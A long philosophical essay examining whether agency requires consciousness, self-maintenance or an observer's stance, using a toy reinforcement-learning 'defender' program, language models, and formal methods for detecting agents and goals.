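Part of this argument concerns what makes a mental state belong to a particular subject. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig has argued that nothing determines whose state an unconscious state is unless it is a disposition to produce a conscious state of the right sort. Simple programs allow another answer. If one computer runs two copies of the defender, each table of weights belongs to the copy whose moves it controls and whose rewards alter it. This kind of ownership doesn't require consciousness, though a critic may say that the table belongs to the program only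 as a branch belongs to a tree, and that a subject is something more. *Consciousness and the first person* (2007) traces Searle's own argument to the assumption that being a subject implies being conscious. Someone who includes consciousness in the meaning of "subject" can't then use the word to prove that agents have to be conscious.

The rest of the argument is about caring. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025), the philosopher Jen Semler argues that wanting something need not involve feeling. For example, Thea wants a marker to write on a whiteboard. This desire doesn't feel like anything to her, but it still explains why she crosses the room to get one. On a popular account of desire, a desire only has to combine with beliefs to produce action.

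A rival account holds that wanting something is partly enjoying getting it or looking forward to getting it. Semler repeats a standard objection, that if getting what one wants causes the pleasure, the pleasure can't be the desire, because a cause is distinct from its effect. A supporter of the rival account can answer that a desire is a disposition to feel pleasure, just as fragility is a disposition to break and not the breaking itself. On this account, the defender would have no desires.

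But people also act for outcomes that they will never experience. A woman who leaves money to a grandchild won't be there to see it spent. She may enjoy the thought of it now, but most philosophers deny that her own pleasure must be her aim. An outcome can matter to somebody because it makes their life go better or worse, or because they choose what to do in light of it. The legacy matters to the woman at least in the second sense, and that is what makes signing the will something she does for her grandchild. The first sense is relevant to whether a being deserves protection, but people can act without considering whether an outcome will make their own lives better or worse.

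In the second sense, outcomes matter a little even to the defender, since each success makes it more likely to repeat the successful move. They matter more to a program like R-Max, which compares predicted outcomes before it moves. Real caring may require more than this, but someone who thinks so has to explain why the extra requirement applies to acting and not just to having a life that can go well.

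### Responsibility and moral zombies

Some philosophers who say that agency requires consciousness mean moral agency. Semler cites Kenneth Himma, who claimed in 2009 that deliberation and understanding require consciousness, and Carissa Véliz, who compared algorithms to "moral zombies" in 2021. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that works exactly as a human does but feels nothing.

Véliz argues that a being that feels nothing can't be responsible for what it does, because it can't understand what it means to hurt someone. In her view, it could have a list of values, with numbers for their importance, but it couldn't value anything, because valuing requires feeling. It therefore couldn't act for moral reasons. She thinks a responsible being needs some sense of what pleasure and pain are like, but it needn't have felt every kind of pain.

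Even if this is right, the zombie could still act without being responsible, as a toddler does when she pushes a cup off a table.

Semler disputes the conclusion about responsibility as well. She argues that moral agency needs four capacities, and that each of them can exist without consciousness:

- **Action.** Kaitlyn takes her passport to Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country, and holding that belief doesn't feel like anything. The leading theories define belief by what a state represents, by patterns of behaviour, or by causes and effects, and none of them mentions feeling. Intentions are similar: there need be nothing it is like to intend to raise an arm.
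- **Moral concepts.** A being that has never been in pain could still know that those who are in pain want it to stop, that causing it is bad, and how it changes what people do. We rely on this outside view of pain whenever we think about somebody else's.
- **Responsiveness to reasons.** This involves noticing what is morally relevant, counting it for or against an action, and adjusting one's decision accordingly. Suppose the short way home would injure a bystander and the long way would hurt nobody. A responsive agent counts the injury against the short way, and would choose differently if the facts were different.
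- **Moral understanding.** Semler borrows a list of six abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills, which include following someone else's explanation of why an act is wrong, explaining it in one's own words, and drawing the right conclusion about a similar case. She says that these abilities involve reasoning, not feeling.

Raffaele Rodogno has objected that nobody can fully grasp what "morally wrong" means without moral emotions. He compares a being without them to a blind woman with a device that tells her the frequency of the light from whatever she touches. She could draw most of the conclusions about colours that sighted people draw, but in his view she couldn't grasp why certain colours calm people. Semler replies that the woman could learn which colours have this effect and study how the brain produces it. Semler adds that it is implausible that the woman has no concept of red at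 all.

Elisa Aaltola bases her argument on psychopaths, who are good at working out what other people feel but don't share those feelings. If psychopaths aren't moral agents, then perhaps moral agency requires shared feeling. Semler answers that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, or that their failings may come from wide-ranging problems with governing themselves. So the evidence from psychopaths doesn't isolate the effect of not sharing feelings.

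### From one unfelt state to a being that never feels

Semler says she needs to show only that some beliefs, desires and intentions are not conscious. Critics have reason to question whether that is enough. Kaitlyn's belief about Switzerland is unfelt, but she feels many other things and could bring the belief to mind at any moment. Searle would accept the example, because on his view the belief gets its content from the conscious thought it could become. The example doesn't show that a being with no conscious states could have beliefs. If the theories of belief that Semler lists are right, such a being could have them, but supporters of phenomenal intentionality reject those theories as complete accounts of belief.

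Experiments on vision have the same limitation. In 1991 Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and their colleagues reported on a woman known as D.F., who had brain damage from carbon monoxide. She did very badly when they asked her to hold a card at the same angle as a slot, which they set at different angles, but when they asked her to post the card through the slot, she turned it to about the right angle as she reached. They concluded that the brain guides movements with visual information that need not reach awareness. They studied only one patient, and researchers still argue about how to interpret her abilities. In 2012 Thomas Schenk reported that she lost her apparent advantage at grasping objects when she could no longer feel them at the end of the reach.

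If Goodale and Milner are right, an unconscious state set the angle of the card when D.F. posted it, so someone can act without being aware of everything that guides the action. But D.F. was awake, understood the request and wanted to comply. The unconscious state helped her carry out a conscious intention, and no experiment of this kind can remove that intention without ending the task. Searle would deny that the state guiding her hand was about the slot if it could never become conscious. David Bourget, another supporter of phenomenal intentionality, argues that unconscious systems of this kind don't seem to have intentionality when we imagine them outside the organisms they belong to.

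Semler's case for moral understanding has the same gap, as she acknowledges. She points out that people understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus although they can't imagine what its pain is like, and that someone who has never been a refugee can grasp why being one matters morally. Véliz can accept both examples, because the people doing the understanding have felt some kind of distress themselves. Semler replies that this limited experience contributes little to their understanding, since ordinary sadness doesn't enable anyone to understand depression. She then asks her opponents to explain why knowing that pain is bad, without having felt any, isn't enough.

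The request is fair, but it doesn't prove that a being without feelings could have moral understanding. Semler calls her claim partly speculative because no such being exists. Her last example is a zombie that has harmed someone, can explain why that was wrong and offers compensation. A zombie would by definition produce all the right words, but supporters of phenomenal intentionality dispute that it would mean anything by them.

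### Committees and companies

Organised groups are a useful test of whether agency requires consciousness, because many philosophers count them as agents and few think that a company feels anything beyond what its members feel. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can be an agent in its own right if it forms judgements and goals and acts on them consistently. They stress that a group's judgements can differ from those of most of its members.

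Suppose three engineers have to decide whether to close a bridge. Their rule is to close it if and only if it is cracked and heavy lorries are due.

| | Is it cracked? | Are heavy lorries due? | Should it close? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each engineer's answers are consistent, but the majority answers are not, because a majority accepts each condition and a majority rejects closure. The committee therefore can't act consistently by adopting the majority view on every question. If it votes on the two conditions and then applies its rule, it will close the bridge, although two of its three members think it should stay open. When a driver asks who closed the bridge, "the committee" is a better answer than any engineer's name.

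If a group such as a committee can be an agent, an agent doesn't have to be conscious itself. But the group's members are conscious, and someone who thinks agency requires consciousness can say that the group's beliefs and aims come from theirs. For this reason Semler doesn't rest her argument on groups, though she mentions work by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who argue that a corporation can act even if no one's first-person thoughts are involved.

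The reply about borrowing raises a problem, because the defender also has conscious designers, who wanted doors blocked and chose the reward accordingly. If a committee can borrow what it needs from its members, perhaps a program can borrow it from its designers. The engineers take part in every decision the committee makes, whereas the designers may be asleep when the defender moves. Someone might insist that this difference matters, but the engineers could go home and leave three programs to vote by the same standards. The committee would still close bridges for the same reasons, and it isn't obvious that it would have stopped acting.

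### What people ordinarily think

Ordinary judgement is divided on whether a thing without feelings can act, although many people find the idea absurd. In an online study published in 2007 by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, more than 2,000 people compared 13 characters in pairs, including a baby, a dog, an adult man, God and a robot. Each survey asked which character had more of one mental capacity, such as the capacity to feel pain. Across 18 capacities, the answers fell mostly along two scales. The researchers called one scale experience, which included hunger, pain and joy, and the other agency, which included self-control, memory and planning. Respondents rated babies high on experience and low on agency, and God the other way round. They gave the robot a moderate amount of agency and hardly any experience.

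So people can think a being is able to plan and control itself without thinking that it feels much. But the researchers used "agency" as a name for a group of capacities, and they didn't ask whether the robot performed actions. Desire, which the standard theory requires for action, fell on the experience scale with hunger and fear. On that point the respondents were closer to the pleasure account of desire than to Semler's view.

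The number of scales also depends on the method. Kara Weisman, Carol Dweck and Ellen Markman (2017) had people rate characters on 40 capacities and found that the capacities fell into three groups, which they called body, heart and mind. Robots still scored much higher on mind, which included perceiving and remembering, than on bodily sensation or emotion.

These studies describe how people think, and people could be wrong about robots, as they were about witches. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) nevertheless argues that the way people ordinarily talk about large language models is a defeasible reason to credit them with knowledge, beliefs and desires, as long as these terms don't imply anything metaphysically demanding. It recommends more caution about attributing consciousness, because that is metaphysically demanding.

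### What would decide the matter

The dispute about whether an unfeeling program can act depends mostly on what makes a state about something. This question matters in recent arguments about language models even when consciousness is set aside. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) surveys theories that explain representation by information, causes, structure or biological-style function, and argues that such models meet key conditions of each. Semler's thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), denies that existing AI systems can act intentionally, on the ground that they have no mental states. Her objection does not rest on their lack of consciousness, so she could accept that a future system acts intentionally even if it felt nothing.

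The main reason for tying belief to consciousness would disappear if a theory could explain, without appeal to feeling, why a belief is about rabbits and not rabbit parts. If every such theory failed and an account based on experience succeeded, the defender's state would probably not be a belief, and its moves would count as actions only under a definition of action that does not require beliefs. Both approaches could also be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that consciousness might consist in the same relations to the world that other theories use to explain how mental states are about things. A program with those relations would then have beliefs and feel something. In that case, anyone who said that the defender's state was really about the attacker or the reward would have to accept that two bags of counters could feel something, or explain which relation the counters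 lack.

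## The case that only self-maintaining systems have goals of their own

Some philosophers think a learning program has no goals of its own because it has no stake in what happens. A bacterium that keeps missing its food dies, but when the defender misses an attacker, its weights stay as they were and the next round begins. These philosophers think this difference explains why the bacterium acts and the defender does not. Their explanation doesn't require the bacterium to feel anything.

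This view comes from the enactive approach, which tries to understand minds through the activity that keeps living bodies going. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde turned it into a definition of agency in *Defining Agency* (2009). They found that rival definitions share the idea of a system that does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in a particular environment, and they drew three conditions for agency from this idea.

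### What an agent has to do for itself

**Individuality.** An agent must mark itself off from its surroundings. A desk, lamp and computer form a single "workplace" only because an office worker uses them together. An agent can't depend on an observer for its boundary in this way, because the observer is also an agent and would need another observer, and so on forever. A living cell avoids this problem by making the membrane that encloses it.

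This condition is not enough by itself. In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) proposes a mathematical test that counts something as an entity if each part makes every other part more probable. He notes that soap bubbles pass. He also defines action and perception, but not the pursuit of goals.

**Interactional asymmetry.** An agent must be the source of its exchanges with its surroundings. It need not supply the energy, because a gliding bird does something although the wind carries it. Nor can we always find the source by measuring what influences what. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in much the same way, under the same forces, except for a split second at the start. Barandiaran and colleagues say that the diver changes the conditions under which she and her surroundings interact. If S is the state of the system and E the state of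 its environment, each affects the other:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Q stands for the conditions that shape the interaction, such as having solid ground underfoot. So far the two sides are on a par. But an agent can also, for a limited time T, change some of these conditions, p, in a way that depends on its own state:

Δp = H_T(S)

The diver's muscles do this when they push her off the edge. Gravity then causes most of her movement, but the dive is still her action.

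An agent must be able to succeed or fail by a standard of its own, a condition called normativity. A cell can fail in this sense, for example by not getting enough food, but a planet following the law of gravity cannot. The cell's standard comes from the way it exists, as a network of processes that each depend on others in the network and would run down without them. Some conditions keep the network going and others destroy it, so they are good or bad for the cell regardless of what anyone thinks about them.

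Together, the conditions define an agent as a self-sustaining network that adjusts its exchanges with its surroundings in ways that help sustain it. The standard example is a bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient. Its metabolism builds its membrane and the molecules the metabolism itself needs. The bacterium swims by rotating its flagella, threads that work like propellers, and it changes how often they switch direction. It has only a signal that rises and falls as it moves, with no map of the sugar or information about its own location. Its adjustments still bring it more sugar over time, and the sugar feeds the metabolism that makes them possible.

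The table gives the verdicts of Barandiaran and colleagues on five cases and adds the trained defender.

| Case | Marks itself off? | Source of the exchange? | Own norms? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell taking in water by osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if this helps the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten whose mother warms it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
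| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trained defender | No | Partly | No | No |

The entry for the bacterium assumes that its swimming depends on its metabolism. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open what to say about a reflex that helps an organism but works independently of the rest of it.

### Why the defender falls short

The defender's four weights don't sustain one another. If someone erased the two for the right arrow, the two for the left arrow would stay as they were. All four would remain in storage even if the program never ran again. The designers also choose the program's boundary, and can count the random-number routine as part of the program or as part of its surroundings.

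The defender does better as a source of its exchanges with the attacker. Nobody pushes it to the left, and every reward changes how it will respond to later arrows. But the attacker starts each exchange, and the defender can't wait, leave or change the game.

The program does worst on norms. A block counts as a success only because the designers give it a 1. If they gave the 1 for a miss instead, the program would learn to miss and be no worse off. Barandiaran and colleagues say that systems which merely optimise "an externally fixed function" should not serve as models of agency.

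The version of the defender that forgets comes closer to meeting the conditions. With the earlier forgetting rate of 2 per cent per round, and each arrow appearing half the time, the weight for a correct move settles at about 25. If the rewards stopped, the weight would fall below 2 in about 160 rounds. The habit lasts only because the program keeps acting on it and succeeding, so in a small way the habit maintains itself.

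This matters because Barandiaran and colleagues say that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, and that a network of habits might sustain itself as a metabolism does. The forgetful defender still seems to fall short, because its habits don't support one another and it does nothing to protect a habit that is fading. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) doesn't count a tornado as a full agent for a similar reason. A tornado helps to keep its own pattern going, but it can do nothing to survive when the weather changes.

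### Language models and pre-programmed objectives

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the conditions to ChatGPT and similar programs. They find that people build these programs and keep them running, and that it is hard to say what the individual would be. It might be the text, the trained network or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes. The programs also lack norms of their own, because training adjusts them to reduce an error measure that somebody else chose. And the programs are only partly the source of what they do. A model is idle until prompted, but then its output feeds back into it, and engineers have added memory, planning and tools that let it give itself further instructions.

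They conclude that a language model is an automaton, "a library-that-talks". They admit that this conclusion depends on their theory of mind, and that if thinking is drawing inferences from representations of the world, it is difficult to deny that such programs are agents.

One piece of their evidence is out of date. A model found its mistakes only when asked, which they took as a sign that it lacked norms. Later models that reason at length before answering often correct themselves unprompted. This doesn't affect their main point, since a program can check its answers against a standard that somebody else gave it.

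Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, reach a similar verdict about current AI in general. They also start from a bacterium and define basic agency as the capacity for goal-directed action that responds to the environment. They borrow three criteria from Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders: an agent interacts with its surroundings, acts without constant direction, and changes its behaviour through experience. They grant that programs trained by reinforcement learning can show goal-directed behaviour, but say that these programs lack genuine agency because they work within "the rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives".

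The defender appears to meet all three criteria. It receives arrows and makes moves, nobody steers it, and it learns. The case against calling it an agent therefore rests on a further requirement, that an agent's objectives be its own. Formosa and colleagues don't think a system must be conscious to meet this requirement, and they leave open the possibility of a future system having basic agency without feeling anything.

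One of their comparisons weakens the argument. When they discuss full autonomy, which requires an agent to examine its own values, they liken current AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression with values others imposed on them. Such a person may lack full autonomy, but she still cooks dinner and walks to work. If the comparison is good, imposed values limit autonomy without removing agency.

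### Whether a derived goal makes the act somebody else's

A derived goal is one that a system has only because a designer or user gave it one. The argument that derived goals rule out agency has four steps:

1. The designers decided what earns the defender a reward.
2. The goal of blocking the attacker is therefore theirs and not the defender's.
3. An act belongs to whoever has the goal it serves.
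4. So the designers block the attacker, and the defender is only their tool.

Step 3 is too strong. A human guard may block a door only because her employer wants it blocked, but she still blocks it herself. Supporters can answer that she took the job for a reason of her own, such as needing the money. An act would then belong to whoever has the goal that ultimately explains it, which is the guard in her case and the designers in the defender's.

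But people did not choose their basic needs either. Natural selection gave us hunger and thirst, yet when a hungry woman makes a sandwich, the act is hers, not evolution's. One answer, as in the case of the stickleback, is that an act can be attributed to designers because they have intentions, but not to evolution, which has none.

Supporters of the self-maintenance view have reason to avoid this answer. Suppose biologists built a bacterium from scratch to swim towards spilled oil and feed on it. They would have chosen its goal and would benefit when it succeeded, but it would still meet the 2009 conditions because it would keep itself alive by eating the oil. If those conditions are right, then a goal can be a system's own even though a designer chose it.

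Their better answer is that hunger reflects a need of the hungry body, while the defender's reward reflects nothing the defender needs. This shifts the argument from who first chose the goal to what the goal does for the system now.

A program's goal can differ from the one its designers intended. Suppose a programming error gives the defender its reward whenever it moves right. It will learn to go right every time, although none of its designers wanted that. *two notions of a goal*, an online essay, distinguishes the states that an agent pursues from the measure by which it registers success. Designers set the measure, sometimes wrongly, but what a program comes to pursue also depends on what happens to it while it learns. Butlin traces a program's goals to this learning, so on his account the designers' choice of reward only partly explains how the program got them.

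A critic can say that the faulty defender's goal belongs to nobody, just as a river can reach the sea without anyone having that goal. The example shows only that the goal isn't the designers'. Barandiaran and Almendros would add that what training rewards or penalises is external to the system. That is more plausible for a language model whose training has ended than for the defender, whose rewards keep changing the weights that its next moves depend on. It is even less plausible for R-Max, which chooses between actions by their predicted rewards. In both programs the reward affects what the program does now, though it doesn't keep the program in existence.

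One might instead require an agent to set its own ultimate goals. De Font Reaulx argues that a related proposal about human goals leads to a regress. Learning seems the natural way to acquire a new ultimate goal, but learning already needs a goal to aim at, so a system that had to learn all its goals could never learn the first. People avoid the regress because biology gives them a starting point, and programs avoid it because their designers give them one. The self-maintenance view also has a good answer to the regress. A cell doesn't have to choose or learn the goal of staying alive, because a cell that did nothing to stay alive would soon stop being a cell.

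### Building a program that maintains itself

If learning programs lack goals of their own because they don't maintain themselves, engineers could try to build ones that do. For example, a cleaning robot could be made to find its own charger and to keep its learned policy in ordinary working memory, which loses its contents without power. The robot would lose its policy if it failed to recharge, so it would seem to have a stake in finding the charger.

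The 2009 definition allows for artificial agents, so its supporters can accept this in principle and still say that the robot does too little for itself. It recharges its battery but can't make a new one or repair its wheels, whereas a bacterium makes most of what it consists of. Barandiaran notes that robots depend on people for their design and their continued existence. A premature baby in an incubator also depends on other people, but her body grows and heals itself once they provide the right conditions. On this view, a robot would be a better candidate for agency the more of itself it renewed, and it could in principle qualify without feeling anything.

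The case is less clear when the danger exists only because of a rule in the program. Suppose the designers of the invasion game start the defender with 20 points, subtract 1 each round, add 2 for each block, and reset its weights if it runs out. The defender breaks even on average while it is still guessing, but gains 0.8 points per round once it blocks nine attacks in ten. Under this rule, what it has learned survives only if it blocks enough attacks. Yet it learns in the same way as it did without the rule, and until a reset it also makes its moves in the same way. It is hard to believe that adding a scoring rule has turned those moves into actions.

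Supporters can reply that this isn't real self-maintenance, because the designers could remove the danger by deleting the rule, whereas nobody can remove a cell's need for energy and leave the cell otherwise unchanged. This difference explains why the cell has needs and the defender has none, but we still need a reason to think that only something with needs can act.

### Acting against one's own survival

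People sometimes do things they know will harm or kill them. A prisoner on hunger strike, for example, refuses food for weeks to protest an unjust law. Her refusal is clearly an action, even though it threatens her survival. If only the norms of staying alive made movements into actions, she would be less of an agent when she refused a meal than when she ate one.

Barandiaran and colleagues anticipate cases like this, saying that norms need not serve biological survival and that the need to maintain habits or a stable psychology can also govern behaviour. Barandiaran and Almendros give the example of a philosopher struggling to write a sentence correctly. Her goal is part of a connected set of interests and plans that, they say, ultimately rests on preserving her identity. The prisoner could likewise be preserving herself as a person of conviction, even while harming her body.

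This works less well for people who act out of character. Suppose a man who has avoided danger all his life sees a stranger drowning, jumps into a freezing river and dies saving her. He preserves neither his body nor his habits. One could say he preserves some deeper identity that nobody had noticed, but if the only evidence for that identity is the jump, any act would count as self-preservation. Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, finds "a problematic ambiguity" in how enactive theorists define value and normativity, and the prisoner and the rescuer show why the definition matters. The theory misdescribes the prisoner if norms come only from survival, but if any self-sustaining pattern can supply norms, it becomes harder to explain why the forgetful defender's habits don't.

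On a more cautious version of the view, an agent must be a self-maintaining system, but not everything it does has to maintain it. The rescuer then qualifies because his body had been maintaining itself for years. But his body would have been doing the same if he had slipped on the bank and fallen in. The jump counts as his action because he saw the woman, wanted to save her and jumped for that reason, and self-maintenance is no part of that explanation. The cautious version could still be true if only self-maintaining systems can want anything, but the argument was supposed to establish that, and the rescuer's goal doesn't support it.

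It therefore seems better to treat self-maintenance as the mark of one kind of agency than as a requirement for all agency. Self-maintenance explains how a bacterium can have needs without a designer, an interpreter or any feeling, and no program discussed so far has needs of that kind. But having needs is separate from weighing alternatives. The bacterium needs sugar but doesn't compare the results of possible actions, while R-Max compares them before every move even though no choice would be good or bad for it.

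## The case that agency depends on how a system is described

On another view, an agent is any system whose behaviour people can usefully predict by assigning it goals and beliefs. It need not be conscious, alive or able to learn. This view makes sense of the way chess players talk about what a program wants, but it may be too broad, because with some ingenuity anyone can assign a goal to anything, even a rock.

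### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. In the physical stance, people work from the laws of physics and what the system is made of. In the design stance, they assume it will do what its makers built it to do, as when they set an alarm clock without knowing how it works. In the intentional stance, they treat it as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to do whatever would best serve those wants given those beliefs.

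All three work on the trained defender. An engineer could follow the voltages, a programmer could look up the weights 9 and 1, and a spectator could say that it wants to block the attacker and thinks he is about to go left. The spectator need not assume that the defender reasons this way. *Understanding the Unforeseen via the Intentional Stance* (2022) makes the general point that an agent may be unaware of the rationale for its behaviour, for example when the behaviour comes from learning rather than planning.

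The stance helps more with some systems than with others. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, but saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because describing its goal ("keep the room near the set temperature") is about as simple as describing its mechanism ("start heating when the room is colder than that"). The third example is a game-playing computer, such as the Go program AlphaGo. The part of AlphaGo that proposes moves can play well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of that part would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but saying that it wants to win takes only a few words.

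The computer scientist John McCarthy argued in 1979 that even a thermostat has beliefs. He said it can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or all right, but has no opinion about anything else, including whether the heating is on. He thought it was easiest to ascribe beliefs to machines whose structure we know, but most useful when we know little about the structure. Searle objected that the study of the mind begins with the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that gives beliefs to thermostats fails as a theory of the mind.

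In 1993 the computer scientist Yoav Shoham showed that describing a system as an agent can fit its behavior and still achieve little. We can describe a light switch as a very cooperative agent that is able to pass current whenever it likes, and does so exactly when it believes we want it to. We tell it what we want by flicking the switch. This description is coherent and fits everything a working switch does, but Shoham said it gains us nothing, because we understand the mechanism well enough to describe it more simply. An agent description is useful only if it does better than the alternatives.

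### Real patterns

In 1991 Dennett argued that the intentional stance is more than a convenient fiction because it can pick out real patterns. He counted a pattern as real if it allows a shorter description of the data than a complete list, even if the pattern has exceptions. Suppose a defender moves left or right to block an attacker and picks the correct side nine times in ten. For someone who already knows the attacker's moves, listing 1,000 of the defender's as left or right takes 1,000 bits. Writing "it blocks him" and encoding the exceptions efficiently takes about 470, plus a few for the rule. No such rule would shorten the record of a defender that moved at random. The saving is a fact about the moves and would exist even if nobody had noticed it.

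But the rule "it goes the way the arrow points" is just as good a shortcut, and it mentions no goal. The two descriptions lead to different predictions when circumstances change. If the arrows reverse their meaning, someone using the arrow rule will expect the defender to keep missing, while someone who assigns it the goal of blocking will expect it to recover with practice. Assigning a goal gives the better prediction if the defender learns, but the arrow rule does if the defender's answers are built in. So there can be evidence that a goal is the better description, but a record of successful blocks is not enough.

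### Whether agency is only ignorance of the mechanism

An undated essay on an online forum, *Agency is bugs and uncertainty*, suggests that we often see agency in things because we can't explain or predict what they do. Users of a faulty program often feel that it is working against them, while its programmer sees bugs. Characters in a computer game seem less like agents as the player learns to predict them. A being that could predict people perfectly would see them as automatons. In the discussion below the essay, its author says that this differs from Dennett's view because failing to predict something forces the stance on us, so we don't really choose it.

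Several readers raised counterexamples. Nobody can predict a coin toss, but few people think coins make choices. The author answers that we expect coins to be random, and that the feeling of agency comes from having no useful prediction, as when a tornado seems to follow someone trying to escape it. This reply explains the coin but not predictable agents. One reader had written a simulated robot that hunts for food particles. He knew exactly how it worked, but was still willing to say it had a limited kind of agency. He also suggested that a predictable opponent in a game seems mechanical because we can predict the opponent's mistakes. If we could predict that the opponent would always find a good move, we would be less inclined to say he plays like a robot.

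If the ignorance view is right about agency itself, and not just about our impression of it, then the same program is an agent for its user but not for its programmer. Reading the defender's four weights would remove its agency without changing the defender. More plausibly, ignorance affects how much we need the intentional stance.

Dennett imagined Martians who can predict everything on Earth from physics alone. They could calculate every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he placed an order for shares. But they would miss something if they didn't notice that many other movements, or a spoken order, would have had the same effect on the market. A programmer who knows all of the defender's code is in a similar position. If a technician swapped the defender's controls, so that the output "left" sent it right, the programmer could work through the learning rule by hand and find that the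 defender's moves would change until it was blocking attacks again. The programmer doesn't need the goal to make this prediction, but the calculation confirms the pattern that the goal describes.

### A goal for every rock

The worst problem for the view is that every possible behaviour perfectly serves some goal. The proof takes only a few lines. Let h stand for everything that has happened to a system and everything it has done up to some moment, and let π(h) be what it does next. If chance plays a part, include the result of each chance event in h. Now define a goal, G, by a scoring rule:

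- 1 point whenever the system does π(h) after history h;
- 0 points whenever it does anything else.

The highest possible score over T moments is T. The system always does π(h), so it scores exactly T, and anything that behaved differently at even one of those moments would score less. The system's behaviour is therefore the only behaviour that maximises G. The proof assumes nothing about the system, so it applies to everything.

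We can define a goal, G, for a rock that rolls down a hill and comes to rest against a wall. The rock gets a point for each moment it is where gravity, friction and the wall have put it, so it gets every point. If it had stayed at the top, we could have defined another goal in the same way, and the rock would have got every point for that too.

We can't use G to predict anything new because we need to know the rock's behaviour before we can write G down. To find out where the rock must be at noon to get its point, we have to work out from physics where it will be at noon. Past behaviour doesn't help us choose between such goals either. One goal might reward the rock for lying still for ever, and another for lying still until midnight and then jumping over the wall. The rock's behaviour before midnight fits both. But we can use "block the attacker" to predict what the defender will learn to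 do when the arrows change their meaning, because that goal doesn't mention left or right.

An even simpler goal gives every behaviour zero points, so anything a system does serves it equally well. A useful test of agency has to exclude both kinds of empty goal without excluding the goals we ordinarily assign to people and animals.

### Comparing an agent with a device

Orseau and colleagues treat the question as a contest between two kinds of explanation. A device description is a rule that takes what has happened to the system so far and gives the probability of each possible output. An agent description consists of a goal, the best way of pursuing it and a rate of error. An observer starts by giving the two kinds equal odds, then works out how probable the system's actual moves would be under each kind, averaging over all the descriptions of that kind. If the averages are A for agents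 and D for devices, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent) = A / (A + D).

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons. Under the device rules, each move depended on the triangle's last move and the contents of the square in front of it. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent descriptions made its route about 940 times as probable as the device descriptions did (the negative logarithms of the probabilities were 11.31 and 18.16). The triangle was therefore an agent with probability 0.999. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device descriptions were favoured by a factor of more than 200 million. The triangle still counted as an agent when it took an inefficient route of 66 steps to the blue balloon, where 36 would have been enough.

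The rock's made-up goal can't win here because it isn't one of the four on the list. In a more general version, the list contains every goal a computer could calculate, and a goal's initial weight halves with each extra bit needed to write it down. A goal that specifies the rock's position at every moment therefore starts with almost no weight.

The result depends on which descriptions the observer allows. In one run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon, then turned away and went to the green one. The figure for devices was 64.49. The figure for agents was 92.14 if they had to keep one goal throughout, so the verdict was device. Allowing agents to switch goals lowered their figure to 30.30 and changed the verdict to agent.

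The defender shows the same dependence. Suppose it blocks 20 attacks in a row, ten after each arrow. If a device has an unknown probability of going left for each arrow, and all values are equally likely beforehand, the method of Orseau and colleagues gives D = 1/11 × 1/11, or 1/121. If blocking is the only goal on the list and every error rate is equally likely beforehand, A = 1/21. The probability that the defender is an agent is then about 0.85. If blocking is instead one of ten equally weighted goals, and the other nine fit the moves very badly, the same moves give an A of about 1/210 and a probability of about 0.37.

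In the most general version, the advantage of an agent description is also limited. A computer program can contain a goal and a planner, so anyone can turn an agent description into a device description by adding a planner of fixed length. The agent description can therefore never be better by more than that added length. Orseau and colleagues suggest reducing the problem by also penalising descriptions that take a long time to compute. This fits Shoham's example, because human predictors care how much work a description saves. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grids, and attempts experiments in more complex environments.

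### Changing what the actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that the comparison of agents with devices might count a rock as an agent if it happened to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, because the comparison uses only what a system actually does. They instead define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent by this definition.

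The main example is a mouse on ice. The mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can choose left or right. It moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3. Suppose an experimenter then changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four, and gives it enough trials to learn this. Choosing left now gets it the cheese with probability 0.7. If the mouse switches to choosing left, it passes the test, because it has adapted to a change in what its actions do.

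The experimenter can also find out what the mouse's goal is. If the cheese turns up regardless of where the mouse goes, and the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it must have cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn these experiments into a procedure for finding the agents in a system and their goals. They prove that the procedure gives the right answer under five assumptions, including that agents always choose whatever best serves their goals. Their results are theorems and worked examples, not measurements of real animals or machines.

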